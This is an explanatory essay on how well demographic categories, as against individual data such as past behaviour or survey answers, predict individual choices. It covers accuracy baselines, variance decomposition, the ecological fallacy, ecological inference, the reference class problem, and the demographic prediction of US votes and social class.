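# Predicting Individual Behaviour from Demographic Categories and from Individual Data

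## Category models, individual-level models and how they are compared

Retailers, political campaigns, insurers and social scientists all try to predict what individuals will do, for example which brand a shopper will pick, how a voter will vote, or whether someone will have a child in the next three years. Some use the groups a person belongs to, such as an age band, income bracket, social class or market segment (customers whom a seller treats alike because it expects them to respond alike). Others use data about the individual, especially past behaviour. Market researchers have argued about which approach works better since at least the 1960s.

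Individual data usually predicts behaviour better than demographic categories do, provided that it is relevant to that behaviour and there is enough of it. According to *The usefulness of socio-demographic variables in predicting purchase decisions* (Islam, Meade and colleagues, 2022), grocery research has repeatedly found over several decades that demographic characteristics add little predictive power once researchers know what people bought before. The same article notes that nobody has a purchase history for a completely new product, so a seller may have only categories to go on. Categories can also predict as well as individual data, or better, when a person's record is very short, when the target is a group total, or when the individual data has little to do with the outcome.

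### What makes a model a category model

A category model gives the same prediction to everyone in the same demographic group, class or segment. An individual-level model uses data particular to each person, such as past choices or detailed answers, so people in the same category can get different predictions. The two are easy to confuse because age and income are also facts about an individual. But if a shop predicts a 60% chance of purchase for every woman over fifty, it is using a category model, even if it has recorded each woman's exact age.

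In *On Individual Risk* (2014), the statistician Philip Dawid considers a forecaster who must predict violent reoffending knowing only each offender's score on a scale with nine categories. The forecaster has to give everyone in a category the same probability, and the right one is that category's reoffending rate. That rate is an average over people who may differ greatly. *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk* (2015) defines a group's risk in the same way, as the arithmetic mean of its members' individual risks. A group risk of 35% is therefore consistent with every member having a 35% risk, and also with 35% of members being certain to reoffend and the rest certain not to.

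Using narrower categories does not solve the problem. Dawid gives the example of Sam, whose life insurer wants to know his risk of dying within twelve months. The insurer can look up the death rate among people who match Sam on age, sex, smoking, diet, drinking and exercise. But a different list of attributes would give a different rate, and the data do not determine which list is right (philosophers call this the reference class problem). Each added attribute also leaves fewer people who match, until only Sam is left and there is no rate to look up. A regression does not need exact matches, because it estimates an effect for each attribute and adds the effects together. It is still a category model with very small categories, since two people with the same attributes get the same number.

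### Three meanings of "individual data"

People use "individual data" to mean long lists of attributes, detailed answers or records of past behaviour. These perform so differently that a claim about individual data means little unless the reader knows which kind it refers to.

Even a long list of attributes can predict individual outcomes poorly. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, in which 160 teams had 12,942 variables on each family and tried to predict outcomes such as a child's school grades or the family's eviction. The best entries did only slightly better than a simple model with four variables, three about the mother at the child's birth and one an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it.

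Surveys and interviews provide detailed answers, which can bear directly on what is being predicted. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026), a study of language models that stand in for survey respondents, isolates the contribution of such answers. It describes the same Europeans to a model once by seven demographic variables and once by those seven plus the rest of their answers to a long survey, about 175 items in all. Because the people are the same, any gap in accuracy has to come from the extra answers.

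A record of past behaviour lists what a person did, such as purchases, votes or places visited. *What Personal Information Improves LLM-Based Next-Location Prediction?* (2026) tested how well a language model could predict where a person would go next. The person's movement history improved the predictions. Demographic attributes raised accuracy by 0.6 percentage points, which is within the range of chance. When the researchers shuffled the attributes between people, accuracy fell by 4.8 points. The model was evidently responding to the attributes, but the correct ones held little information about the next destination. Even when the researchers withheld all movement history, attributes did not help, and the model was right 2.6% of the time without them and 2.4% with them.

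Nearly all individual-level models also learn from other people, so they differ less from category models than the names suggest. Dawid's example is Karl, a student about to sit a statistics exam. One can estimate his risk of failing from his own results in other exams, or from how other students did in statistics. Both estimates are defensible and usually differ. A good forecast needs Karl's record to judge his ability and other students' results to judge how hard the exam is, with weights that depend on how much evidence each supplies.

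*A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) presents Chiron, a model that predicts a person's withheld responses from that person's other records after training on many other people. On new individuals it was right 52.2% of the time, against 38.9% to 42.5% for rival models with the same records. In four areas of behaviour excluded from its prediction training, it scored 39.1% and the rivals 31.2% to 37.0%. Its lead over the best rival shrank from about ten percentage points to two, so much of its advantage probably came from training on other people's behaviour in the same area.

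### Scoring a prediction

A model can be scored fairly only on held-out data, meaning cases not used to fit it. A model with enough parameters can reproduce chance patterns in the data it was fitted to, which is called overfitting. Cranmer and Desmarais (2016), in *What can we Learn from Predictive Modeling?*, describe two ways to guard against this. One is to set aside a random 30% to 50% of the cases as a test set. The other is cross-validation, in which the researcher splits the data into several parts, fits the model on all but one, tests it on the part left out, and repeats this until each part has been used for testing.

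Testing a model on data it was not fitted to can change a conclusion. Dawid recounts a study of released offenders in which the chance of rearrest over four years was 52% for those with low activity in one brain region and 31% for those with high activity. When other researchers cross-validated the result, adding the brain scans to the model improved its accuracy by less than 3%. The choice of what data to hold out also matters. Holding out whole people shows how well a model predicts people it has not seen. The test that matters for an individual-level model is whether it can predict some of a person's answers, or their later shopping trips, from the rest of that person's record.

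**Accuracy** is the share of predictions that turn out right. It is informative only when compared with a **baseline**, the accuracy of a prediction that uses no information about the person. For example, a model might guess whether commuters drive or take the train and be right for 60 out of 100 of them. In a town where half drive and half take the train, always guessing "drive" would be right for 50, so the model beats the baseline. In a town where 60 out of 100 drive, always guessing "drive" would be as accurate as the model, and where 80 drive, it would be more accurate.

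In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had a language model predict how 1,052 American adults answered questions from the General Social Survey, a standard survey of attitudes. Given only a person's demographic attributes, the model was right 60.4% of the time. Random guessing would have scored 35%, but giving everyone the sample's most common answer to each question scored 59.3%, only 1.1 percentage points below the model.

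Comparing models needs even more care when the outcome happens to few people. Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026), in *Births are difficult to predict*, report a contest to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child within three years. In the population registers, 15% did. The best register model identified 64% of them and correctly predicted no child for 91% of the others. Its overall accuracy was therefore about 87%, compared with 85% for predicting that nobody would have a child.

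For this reason the contest used the **F1 score**, which ignores people correctly predicted not to have a child. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of predicted births that happened, here 55%) and recall (the share of actual births that the model predicted, here 64%), which gives 0.59. A model with a handful of demographic variables scored 0.19. A rule that predicted a birth for everybody would score 0.26 at that birth rate, so the demographic model's lower score probably reflects how rarely it gave anyone a better than even chance of having a child. F1 also depends on how common the outcome is. The best model built on survey data scored 0.76 in a sample where 22% had a child, but 0.63 when the organisers reduced that share to the registers' 15%.

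One remedy is to build the baseline into the score. Domingue, Rahal and colleagues (2025), in *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach*, treat prediction as a bet. The score is the expected winnings per dollar staked for a bettor who has the better predictions, at odds set by the baseline. For survival on the *Titanic*, a model with only sex and passenger class scored about 35 cents per dollar against a baseline of the overall survival rate. Two categories can therefore improve predictions substantially when the outcome depends strongly on them.

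The choice of baseline is partly a matter of judgement. Cranmer and Desmarais complain that researchers too often use a baseline in which nothing is related to anything, which almost any model can beat. They recommend comparing a new model with the best existing one or, failing that, with one built only from patterns in the outcome itself. When they tested models of the outbreak of serious conflicts between states, those built only from such patterns generally beat those built on outside characteristics. Market researchers found something similar when they compared past purchases with demographics as predictors.

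When the outcome is an amount, such as a personality score or a sum spent, researchers use correlation and typical error instead of accuracy. **Correlation** (r) runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely predictions and outcomes rise and fall together, but not whether the predictions are at the right level. Park and colleagues also had their model predict scores on five personality traits. With demographic attributes alone, the correlation was high, at 0.73, but the typical error was 0.65 points on a five-point scale, the same as from predicting the sample average for everyone.

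The **share of variance explained**, written R², does take the level into account:

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

Here yᵢ is what person i did, ŷᵢ is the prediction and ȳ is the average. The top sum is the model's squared errors, and the bottom sum is the squared errors from predicting the average for everyone. R² is 1 for a perfect model, 0 for a model no better than the average, and negative for a worse one. In the Fragile Families Challenge, where Salganik and colleagues computed R² on held-out families, the best entries reached about 0.2 for two of the six outcomes and about 0.05 for the other four. When a straight line links prediction and outcome, R² is the square of the correlation, so an r of 0.3 means that the model explains 9% of the variance.

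A low R² need not mean a bad model. *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* (Martin, Hofman and colleagues, 2016) separates errors that better data or methods could remove from errors due to chance, which no amount of information would remove. The distinction matters most for yes-or-no outcomes. If someone has exactly a 60% chance of buying a product on each trip, a forecaster who knows this and predicts 0.6 will be off by 0.4 when the person buys it and by 0.6 when they don't.

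**Test-retest agreement**, how often people give the same answer when asked again, helps gauge how much of the error in predicting survey answers is of this kind. When Park and colleagues asked participants the same questions two weeks apart, their answers agreed 79.5% of the time. The model given interviews and survey answers reached 72.8%, about two thirds of the way from the accuracy of always predicting the most common answer to the participants' own consistency. A model can exceed the test-retest figure, because if someone gives their usual answer to a yes-or-no question nine times in ten, two of their answers will agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), but a model that always predicted their usual answer would be right 90% of the time.

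### A shop with two groups of customers

A made-up shop with two customer groups of equal size, A and B, illustrates the two kinds of model. Customers in group A buy the shop's own brand on 60% of their trips on average and customers in group B on 40%, so the rate for the whole shop is 50%.

Each customer has a personal rate, the share of trips on which they buy the own brand. The rates in each group have a standard deviation of 0.20, which is roughly how far a typical member is from the group's average. Group A's rates follow a Beta(3,2) distribution. A Beta distribution is a curve that describes how rates are spread between 0 (never buys) and 1 (always buys). Its two numbers act as weights for buying and not buying. The average is 3/(3+2), or 0.60, and the larger the sum of the two numbers, the more tightly people cluster around that average. Group A's curve peaks at two thirds and tails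 off towards zero. About 64% of its members buy the own brand on between 40% and 80% of trips, with roughly 18% below that range and 18% above it. Group B follows Beta(2,3), the mirror image, with its peak at one third.

A category model predicts 0.60 for everyone in A and 0.40 for everyone in B. An individual-level model also uses the customer's own earlier trips. Neither model can use the customer's personal rate directly, because the shop observes only purchases, and a customer with a rate of 0.35 may buy the own brand three times in a row.

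Two assumptions keep the arithmetic manageable. Each customer's rate of buying the own brand stays the same over time, and each trip is independent of the others given that rate, so buying the own brand today doesn't change the chance of buying it tomorrow. Real shoppers stock up, switch during promotions and change their habits, and any of these makes past purchases a poorer guide to future ones than they are in this example.

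## How much behaviour varies within a category

The two groups in the made-up shop have different averages, but customers in the same group differ from one another more than the groups do. The law of total variance measures both kinds of difference. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and the law splits the variance of any behaviour into a part between categories and a part within them:

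Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | G]) + E[Var(Y | G)]

Y is the behaviour and G is the category. The between-category variance, Var(E[Y | G]), is the variance of the category averages, so it is large when those averages lie far apart. The within-category variance, E[Var(Y | G)], is the variance among members of the same category, averaged over all categories. A category model gives everyone in a category the same prediction, so it can explain at most the between-category variance.

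### Variance and accuracy in the shop

The group averages, 0.60 and 0.40, each lie 0.10 from the shop's average of 0.50, so the between-group variance of customers' personal rates is 0.10², or 0.01. The standard deviation within each group is 0.20, which gives a within-group variance of 0.20², or 0.04. The total variance is 0.05, so the category explains 20% of the variance in customers' personal rates.

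It explains much less of what a customer does on any one trip. A yes-or-no outcome with probability p has variance p(1 − p), which for the whole shop is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Differences between customers' rates account for 0.05 of that. The other 0.20 is chance and would remain even if the shop knew every customer's rate.

| Source of variation in a single choice | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between the averages of A and B | 0.01 | 4% |
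| Differences between customers in the same group | 0.04 | 16% |
| Chance on each trip | 0.20 | 80% |
| Total | 0.25 | 100% |

Accuracy gives a similar picture. The category model predicts the own brand for everyone in A and another brand for everyone in B, and it is right on 60% of trips. Now suppose the shop knew each customer's exact rate and predicted whatever that customer was more likely to do. In group A, 68.75% of customers have a rate above one half, and on average they buy the own brand on 70.9% of trips. The other 31.25% buy it on 36% of trips on average, so predicting another brand for them is right 64% of the time. Together:

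0.6875 × 0.709 + 0.3125 × 0.64 = 0.6875

The accuracy is 68.75%, which is coincidentally also the share of customers with a rate above one half. Group B is the mirror image and gives the same accuracy.

Most of the stable variation lies within the groups, and a shop that ignores it predicts the less likely choice for nearly a third of its customers. But knowing each customer's stable preferences perfectly would reduce the category model's 40% error rate by only 8.75 percentage points. The remaining error is due to chance, and data about past purchases would reduce it only if they also included information about the particular trip.

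How much individual data could add depends on how much the group's members differ. If every member of group A bought the own brand exactly 60% of the time, knowing each person's rate would add nothing. If 60% of members always bought it and the rest never did, knowing each person's rate would make every prediction correct. The category model would be right 60% of the time in both cases.

### Why totals are easier to predict than people

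The same category model predicts totals very well. Suppose 10,000 customers from group A make one trip each. The model predicts 6,000 own-brand purchases. Each purchase has a variance of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so if the customers' choices are independent, the total has a variance of 2,400 and a standard deviation of about 49. The actual number will therefore fall between 5,900 and 6,100 roughly 95% of the time, even though the model gets about 4,000 of the 10,000 individual choices wrong.

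The total can be predicted accurately because individual errors cancel. About 4,000 customers predicted to buy the own brand did not, but the model gave each customer only a 60% chance of buying it, so those who did not buy are offset by those who did. As the number of customers grows, the standard deviation of the total grows only with its square root, and so shrinks relative to the total.

Individual data adds little to a prediction of the total. If a shop knew all 10,000 personal rates, it would predict their sum, and the only remaining uncertainty would be chance on each trip, which has a variance of 0.20 per customer. The standard deviation of the total would fall from 49 to 45. A manager who only wants to know how much to stock has almost no reason to look at individual records, as long as the group average is right.

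If the average is out of date and group A's true rate has fallen to 55%, the model will overestimate purchases by about 500, ten times the standard deviation. Adding customers does not help, because the error grows in proportion to their number. The average can also be right for the group but wrong for the customers who visit on a given day. If frequent shoppers are more likely than occasional ones to choose the own brand, the rate per trip will be higher than the rate per customer.

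Errors that all members share do not cancel either. Suppose rival promotions, the weather and other events move everybody's rate up or down together, with a standard deviation of three percentage points from day to day. The standard deviation of the total rises from 49 to about 304. The variance of a sum includes the covariance of every pair of customers, and 10,000 customers make almost 50 million pairs. A correlation of less than 0.004 between any two customers' choices is enough to produce this increase, and is too small to notice by studying individuals.

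### The ecological fallacy

Cancellation causes trouble when researchers infer individual behaviour from group averages. Before mass surveys became common, social scientists often had only percentages for areas, and they correlated those percentages to learn how people behaved, in studies of voting, delinquency and birth rates. *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (Robinson, 1950) tested this practice using 1930 US census data on the race, birthplace and literacy of people aged ten and over. Robinson calculated the same correlations for nine regions, for the 48 states and for individuals.

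| Correlation with being illiterate | Nine regions | 48 states | Individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being Black | 0.946 | 0.773 | 0.203 |
| Being foreign-born | −0.619 | −0.526 | 0.118 |

The correlation between race and illiteracy among individuals is 0.203, and its square is 0.041, so race explained about 4% of the variance between people, the same share as the category in the shop. Someone relying on the regional correlation would wrongly conclude that race was an almost perfect guide to whether a person could read. In the census, about 16% of Black people and 3% of white people were illiterate. This is a large gap, but most Black people could read, and 61% of illiterate people were white.

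Regions with more immigrants had less illiteracy, although immigrants were more often illiterate than native-born people (about 10% against 3%). The usual explanation is that immigrants settled mainly where native-born people were well schooled. Inferring from the regional pattern that immigrants were more literate would be an **ecological fallacy**, the mistake of assuming that a relationship between group averages also holds between individuals.

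Robinson traced the gap to a piece of arithmetic much like the law of total variance, but for two variables at once. Rearranged, his equation is:

r = ηₓηᵧ · r(areas) + √(1 − ηₓ²) · √(1 − ηᵧ²) · r(within)

Here r is the correlation between individuals, r(areas) is the correlation between area percentages, and r(within) is the average correlation among people in the same area. The terms ηₓ² and ηᵧ² are the shares of each variable's variance that lie between areas. When nearly all the variation is among people in the same area, these shares are small and r(areas) gets very little weight, so r(areas) can be close to 1 while r is close to 0. Merging states into regions averages out more of the individual variation, so the correlations in the table are higher for larger areas.

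Area totals also don't show how a trait is divided between groups. Of New England's 6.7 million residents aged ten and over, 76,000 were Black and 244,000 were illiterate. Those totals are consistent with anywhere from none to all of the Black residents being illiterate, and the actual number was 4,000.

Many researchers concluded from Robinson's work that only individual data is worth analysing. The sociologist Glenn Firebaugh, quoted in a Harvard Medical School article on a later reanalysis of the data, considers that an overinterpretation. In that reanalysis, *Response*, Subramanian, Jones and colleagues (2009) found that the racial and immigrant make-up of the states could not explain the large differences in illiteracy between them. Illiteracy was higher in states whose laws segregated schools, and the effect was strongest for Black people. Knowing where a person lives can therefore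 improve a prediction based on their race and birthplace. This is still category information, since everyone of the same race in the same state gets the same prediction.

### Recovering group behaviour from totals

Researchers have also tried to estimate each group's behaviour statistically from area totals, a task known as ecological inference. It matters most for elections, because the ballot is secret. Freedman, Klein and colleagues (1998), in *On “Solutions” to the Ecological Inference Problem*, give the example of a precinct with 100 Hispanic and 400 other voters, in which a Hispanic candidate gets 90 votes. Anywhere from 0 to 90 of those votes could have come from Hispanic voters. If the candidate had received 450 votes, at least 50 must have come from Hispanic voters, so the totals alone can narrow the range considerably in lopsided precincts.

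Getting a single number requires an assumption. Assuming that ethnicity makes no difference to voting within a precinct gives 18 of the 90 votes. The statistician Leo Goodman developed another method in the 1950s, which plots the vote against the group's share of the population across many areas, fits a line, and extends it to a share of 100%. This is valid only if members of the group behave the same on average wherever they live.

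Inferring how individuals voted from county totals can fail badly. *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference* (Kuriwaki and McCartan, 2026) plots the county vote for the segregationist George Wallace in the 1968 presidential election against the Black share of the population. In North Carolina, his vote rises with the Black share, although in a survey of the former Confederate states 0.3% of Black voters said they had voted for him. This pattern arose because White voters supported him more strongly where more Black people lived.

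*A Solution to the Ecological Inference Problem* (King, 1997) combined Goodman's regression with the limits that each area's totals impose, and reported more than 16,000 comparisons with known individual-level answers as evidence that the method works. Freedman and colleagues tested the method on other data with known answers. They found that its estimates were far from the truth and about the same as those from plain regression, and that its warning signs were unreliable. Assuming no difference between groups within a precinct gave better estimates. *The Future of Ecological Inference Research* (King, 1999) replied that the critics had misrepresented parts of the method.

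More recent evidence mostly supports the critics. Kuriwaki and McCartan show that King's method depends on the same assumption as Goodman's, that a group's behaviour does not vary with its share of the local population. They tried several methods on North Carolina's voter register, which lists each person's race and party. On the register, 73.8% of Black and 19.5% of white voters were Democrats, a gap of 54 percentage points. King's method estimated a gap of 72 points. Adding information on income, education, age and urban location to a newer method reduced the error but did not remove it. Black voters in heavily Black precincts were more Democratic than those in mixed ones, and the estimates rely most on the heavily Black precincts.

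The same problem made the methods underestimate how many people vote for different parties in different contests. In one Wisconsin district, 16% of Biden voters chose the Republican candidate for the House of Representatives. Regression gave an estimate of 9% and implied that 102% of Trump voters had chosen the Republican.

Area data therefore seem able to show the direction of a difference between groups, and sometimes its rough size, if researchers can control for what makes areas different. But ecological inference can estimate at most a category average. Even a perfect estimate that 73.8% of Black voters are registered Democrats would explain none of the variation among Black voters.

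### Whether finer categories help

Using more attributes can make the people in each category more alike. In principle, splitting a category can move variance from within categories to between them, but never the reverse. Suppose another attribute divides each of the shop's groups in half, with average rates of 0.70 and 0.50 in A and 0.50 and 0.30 in B. The between-category variance doubles to 0.02, and the categories now explain 8% of the variance of a single choice.

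Accuracy, however, stays at 60%, because a yes-or-no prediction changes only when a category's average crosses one half, and here none does. The finer categories do produce better probabilities, which matter for decisions such as how many coupons to print.

The drawback of finer categories is that each has fewer people from whom to estimate its average. The table shows how a sample of 2,000 customers divides into smaller groups as the shop combines more attributes.

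| Attribute added | Number of cells | Average customers per cell |
|---|---|---|
| Sex (2 categories) | 2 | 1,000 |
| Age band (6) | 12 | 167 |
| Income band (5) | 60 | 33 |
| Education (4) | 240 | 8 |
| Region (10) | 2,400 | 0.8 |
| Household type (5) | 12,000 | 0.2 |

With 33 customers in a cell and one trip from each, the estimated purchase rate has a standard error of almost nine percentage points. If customers were assigned to cells evenly at random, about 43% of the 2,400 cells and 85% of the 12,000 would be empty. Real customers are not spread evenly, so the share of empty cells would be higher. A larger sample allows more attributes, but only up to a point, because 33 yes-or-no attributes make 8.6 billion combinations, more than the number of people alive.

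Whether a split is worth making depends on how much it separates the averages. If an attribute divides a group into equal halves whose averages lie a distance d above and below the group's, using it reduces the expected squared error by d². But the shop must then estimate each average from half as many customers, which for group A adds about 0.12/n to the squared error, where n is the number of customers in each half. If d is ten points, the split lowers the error overall once each half has about 11 customers. If d is two points, each half needs about 300. People usually think of the strong attributes first, and later ones tend to overlap with them, so the gains shrink while the number of cells multiplies.

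Regression and methods that estimate small cells partly from similar ones can use many more attributes than exact matching can. Both assume that people in different cells are alike in certain respects, and a nearly empty cell has too little data to test that assumption.

### The reference class problem

Even with enough data, one must still choose which category to use. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, discuss an example from the philosophical literature. Of 1,000 people at a rodeo, only 10 paid for admission. The crowd included ten former Boy Scouts, 9 of whom paid, and three Canadians, 2 of whom paid. Alfred was the only Canadian former Boy Scout there. The probability that he did not pay is 99% based on the whole crowd, 10% based on the former Boy Scouts and 33% based on the Canadians. All three rates are correct, and Alfred belongs to all three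 groups.

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class for which reliable data exists. This rules out using the whole crowd, but it doesn't settle whether to use Canadians or former Boy Scouts, since neither group contains the other. The natural choice would be people who belong to both groups, but Alfred is the only one. Reichenbach's rule also doesn't specify how much data counts as reliable, which is the main difficulty with groups of only ten and three people.

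Hájek (2007) argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that versions of this difficulty affect all the main interpretations of probability, although people often think it affects only those that define probability as a frequency in a group. For example, people who treat probabilities as degrees of belief have to decide which facts about Alfred to take into account when they form a belief about him.

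A machine learning model can use hundreds of attributes without anyone choosing a class. In *The Deep Neural Network Approach to the Reference Class Problem*, Buchholz (2023) argues that neural networks can avoid the reference class problem in certain cases, because they can learn from very many attributes without overfitting. Roth and Tolbert disagree, pointing out that equally accurate networks often give the same person different predictions, as one would expect if each network grouped people differently.

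Roth and Tolbert propose a way to reconcile two models that disagree substantially about many people, using a large number of predictions. One can collect everyone to whom the first model gives a clearly higher probability than the second, and check how often the event happened in that group. The models' average predictions for the group differ, so at least one must be wrong. Correcting it lowers that model's squared error, and since the error cannot fall below zero, repeating the procedure must eventually bring the models into near agreement. In their example, around 34,000 cases are enough to make two fairly good models agree to within five percentage points for 95% of people.

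This is reassuring for an insurer or a hospital that makes thousands of predictions, but models can agree without capturing how individuals differ. If two models of the shop both predict 0.60 for everyone in group A, they agree perfectly but miss all the variation within the group. Roth and Tolbert accept that the problem remains for Alfred.

The narrowest class for any person contains only that person, so Sam's insurer in Dawid's example had no death rate to look up for it. But a shopper makes many trips, so the shop can estimate a rate for her alone from her earlier purchases.

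## How well demographics and social class predict votes, tastes and life outcomes

In the made-up shop, the category explained 4% of the variance in a single choice. Real demographic categories explain roughly three times as much of the variance in how Americans vote for president. Models that rely on them still mispredict the choice of about one voter in three.

### Votes

The American National Election Studies (ANES) are national surveys that ask Americans about themselves and their vote. To test how well demographics predict votes, a model can be fitted to 80% of the voters in one survey, using only age, gender, race, education and income, and then used to predict whether each of the other 20% chose the Democrat or the Republican. Over the presidential elections from 1952 to 2020, a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of attributes into a probability, averages 64.5% accuracy.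 A random forest, which averages many decision trees, gets 63.9%. Forests can detect combinations that a plain regression misses, such as a gender gap that exists only among graduates. Since the forest does no better here, the five attributes probably contain little more information that would improve the predictions.

A fair baseline is higher than 50%, because some elections are lopsided. Over those 18 elections, the popular-vote winner took about 54% of the two-party vote on average, so demographics improve on that baseline by roughly ten points. Adding religion, church attendance, region, type of area, work, home ownership and marital status raises accuracy to about 67%.

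Neither figure has risen over time, although commentators often describe American demographic groups as sorting into rival camps. One reason may be that a shrinking racial divide among voters offset a growing educational divide between 2012 and 2020. In 2020 the best purely demographic models still misclassified 34% of voters.

Results for the 2024 election look much the same. Li and Yao (2026), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Persona Simulation in Opinion Prediction with GPT-4.1*, fitted a logistic regression to 2,882 ANES voters, using ten demographic variables that included income, education, sexual orientation and spouse's race. It classified 64.8% of the voters correctly, compared with 53.2% for guessing that everyone voted for Kamala Harris. Li and Yao describe no held-out test, so accuracy on new voters may be a little lower.

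Groups can differ greatly in how they vote even though these scores are modest. *Racial/Ethnic and Socioeconomic Status Differences in Voting Behavior*, another analysis of the 2024 ANES, reports that the odds of voting for Harris were 9.4 times as high for Black respondents as for white respondents, after adjusting for education, income, party and other attributes. (The odds are the probability of voting for Harris divided by the probability of not voting for her.) The odds were 6.9 times as high for respondents with the most education as for those who had not finished high school.

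Each of these ratios compares only two groups, while accuracy depends on everybody. Li and Yao put Harris's share of the Black vote at 83%. But only about 11% of voters in the ANES sample were Black, so guessing "Harris" for all of them instead of flipping a coin adds less than four points to accuracy over the whole electorate. The education ratio compares the top 14% of the sample with the bottom 8%, and most people are in between.

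A voter's own answers predict far better, as the ANES results for 1952 to 2020 show.

| What the model uses | Accuracy on held-out voters |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the voter (always guess the popular-vote winner) | about 54% |
| Age, gender, race, education, income | about 64% |
| The same plus religion, region, work, home ownership, marital status and similar | about 67% |
| The first five plus party identification on a seven-point scale | never above 85% before 1992, usually 90% or more since 1996 |

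Positions on policy issues add only half a point on average once the model includes party identification. Everything else in the surveys adds a further 7.9 points, though much less in recent years, when party identification has left little to explain. Some of those extra items are close to a question about the vote itself, such as a useful 2016 item on whether the respondent thought the Democratic candidate was honest. Party identification has the same weakness to a lesser degree, since people who call themselves strong Republicans have nearly told the interviewer how they will vote. The jump from 64% to 90% therefore reflects both how close the question is to the behaviour and the use of individual answers.

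### Forecasting elections from demographics

Individual errors cancel in a total, so one might expect demographics to do better at forecasting whole elections. Kevin Phillips's *The Emerging Republican Majority* (1969) and John Judis and Ruy Teixeira's *The Emerging Democratic Majority* (2002) both relied on this idea, and both influenced presidential campaigns. Calvo, Pons and Shapiro (2025), in *Pitfalls of Demographic Forecasts of US Elections*, tested how such forecasts would have done. They write the Republican share of the vote as

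V = Σ n_g p_g

where n_g is group g's share of the voters and p_g is the share of that group voting Republican. A demographic forecast updates n_g and leaves p_g alone. It fails if the electorate changes in unexpected ways, if groups change their minds, or if the parties change what they offer.

Calvo and colleagues avoided the first problem by assuming that the forecaster knows the future electorate perfectly, including who turns out. They fitted a logistic regression to the voters in each ANES survey from 1952 onwards, using age, gender, race, education, income and the population density of the voter's district, then applied it to the people who actually voted in later elections. One election ahead, the forecasts were no better than assuming that the last result would repeat, and their typical error was 22% larger than that of always predicting a 50–50 split. Forecasts up to five elections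 ahead were no better.

Part of the explanation is that demographics change slowly. From one election to the next, the model predicts shifts only about an eighth as large as the typical change in the actual result. Over longer periods, demographics can change more, but so can each group's preferences. Predicted votes for the same demographic profiles correlate at 0.82 between consecutive elections and at 0.72 between elections five apart.

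Richer models explain more of the variation in individual votes but don't forecast later elections any better. The basic model's typical error on individual votes is 6.9% below that of a model giving everyone the same probability, which means it explains about 13% of the variance. Adding religion, occupation, region and other attributes raises that to about 23%, and using a random forest raises it to about 33%. The relationships found with the longer list of attributes are also less stable, with a correlation of 0.77 after one election. Part of what the richer models learn seems to be specific to the election that produced the data. Calvo and colleagues also tried averaging over several elections, which helped marginally at best, and extrapolating each group's recent trend, which made the forecasts worse.

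Models fitted to county totals did worst. In 2020 the county model implied that turning every adult high-school graduate into a college graduate would cut the Republican share by 73 percentage points, compared with 22 points in the model fitted to individuals. This looks like Robinson's ecological fallacy. The county model predicted large swings that did not happen. Its typical error at the longest horizon was more than three times the error from assuming that the last result would repeat one election ahead.

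Parties also change, and they can make a forecast wrong by acting on it. After losing in 2012, the Republican party published a report that cited the growing minority share of the population and urged the party to court Latino voters. Calvo and colleagues find that party platforms on eleven policy issues tended to move in the direction that demographic change should have pushed voters, although the estimate is imprecise.

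The 50–50 benchmark does well partly because national elections in the United States have been close. In congressional elections, where one party often held the House for long periods, predicting a repeat of the last result was usually more accurate than predicting an even split. Demographic forecasts did no better than that simpler rule.

Their data stop in 2020, but preferences drifted again in 2024. According to Rasmussen Reports' *How the New Catalist Report on 2024 Compares to the Exit Polls*, data from the voter-file firm Catalist show nearly every demographic group moving towards Donald Trump, except some categories of white women and older Black voters. His national margin improved by six points. The pre-election surveys behind the COVID States Project's *Demographic vote prediction tool*, with about 43,000 respondents in 2020 and 52,000 in 2024, also show the education gap spreading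 to non-white groups, among whom it had been inconsistent in 2020. A forecaster who applied 2020 group preferences to the 2024 electorate would have missed both changes, and the errors would not have cancelled out because nearly every group moved towards Trump.

### Social class

Calvo and colleagues' longer list of attributes includes occupation, in six broad groups. Sociologists disagree about how to group occupations into classes and whether class still matters much.

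The British sociologist John Goldthorpe and his collaborators group people by employment relations. Their scheme, which usually has around seven classes, separates employers, the self-employed and employees, then divides employees by type of contract. A manager or an engineer typically has a salary, a career ladder and some security, in return for work that an employer can't easily monitor. A machine operator sells a measured amount of labour and is easier to replace. Goldthorpe defends such broad classes on the grounds that employment relations affect security and prospects in similar ways across many occupations, so the theory predicts which outcomes class should influence.

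In *Class and Status* (2007), Tak Wing Chan and John Goldthorpe used British data to compare class and social status as predictors. They inferred status from patterns of friendship between occupations. Class was the better predictor of economic security, of voting Conservative or Labour, and of left–right attitudes. Status was the better predictor of cultural consumption and of attitudes to authority and personal freedom.

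Kim Weeden and David Grusky (2005), in *The Case for a New Class Map*, argue that broad classes leave out much of what matters about work. Priests and engineers are both professionals, but different kinds of people choose the two occupations, and they train differently and work with different colleagues. Using American survey data on life chances, lifestyles and attitudes, Weeden and Grusky found that a detailed scheme of more than a hundred occupations captured considerably more of the differences between people than broad schemes did.

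Their result is good evidence that occupations differ within a class. It is less clear how much the result helps predict an individual's behaviour, because a survey of 2,000 people would average only 20 people in each of 100 occupations.

The claim that class has become less important rests largely on voting. Terry Nichols Clark and Seymour Martin Lipset made it in *Are Social Classes Dying?* (1991), based partly on a decline in class voting. The traditional measure, the Alford index, is the percentage of manual workers who vote for left-wing parties minus the percentage of non-manual workers who do. Critics reply that this two-way split is too crude. If professionals move left while managers stay on the right, the index falls, although class may predict votes as well as before. Geoffrey Evans and James Tilley (2017), in *The New Politics of Class*, accept that class voting fell in Britain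 but attribute this mainly to Labour's move to the centre, after which many working-class people stopped voting. On that account, class could regain its predictive power if the parties moved apart again.

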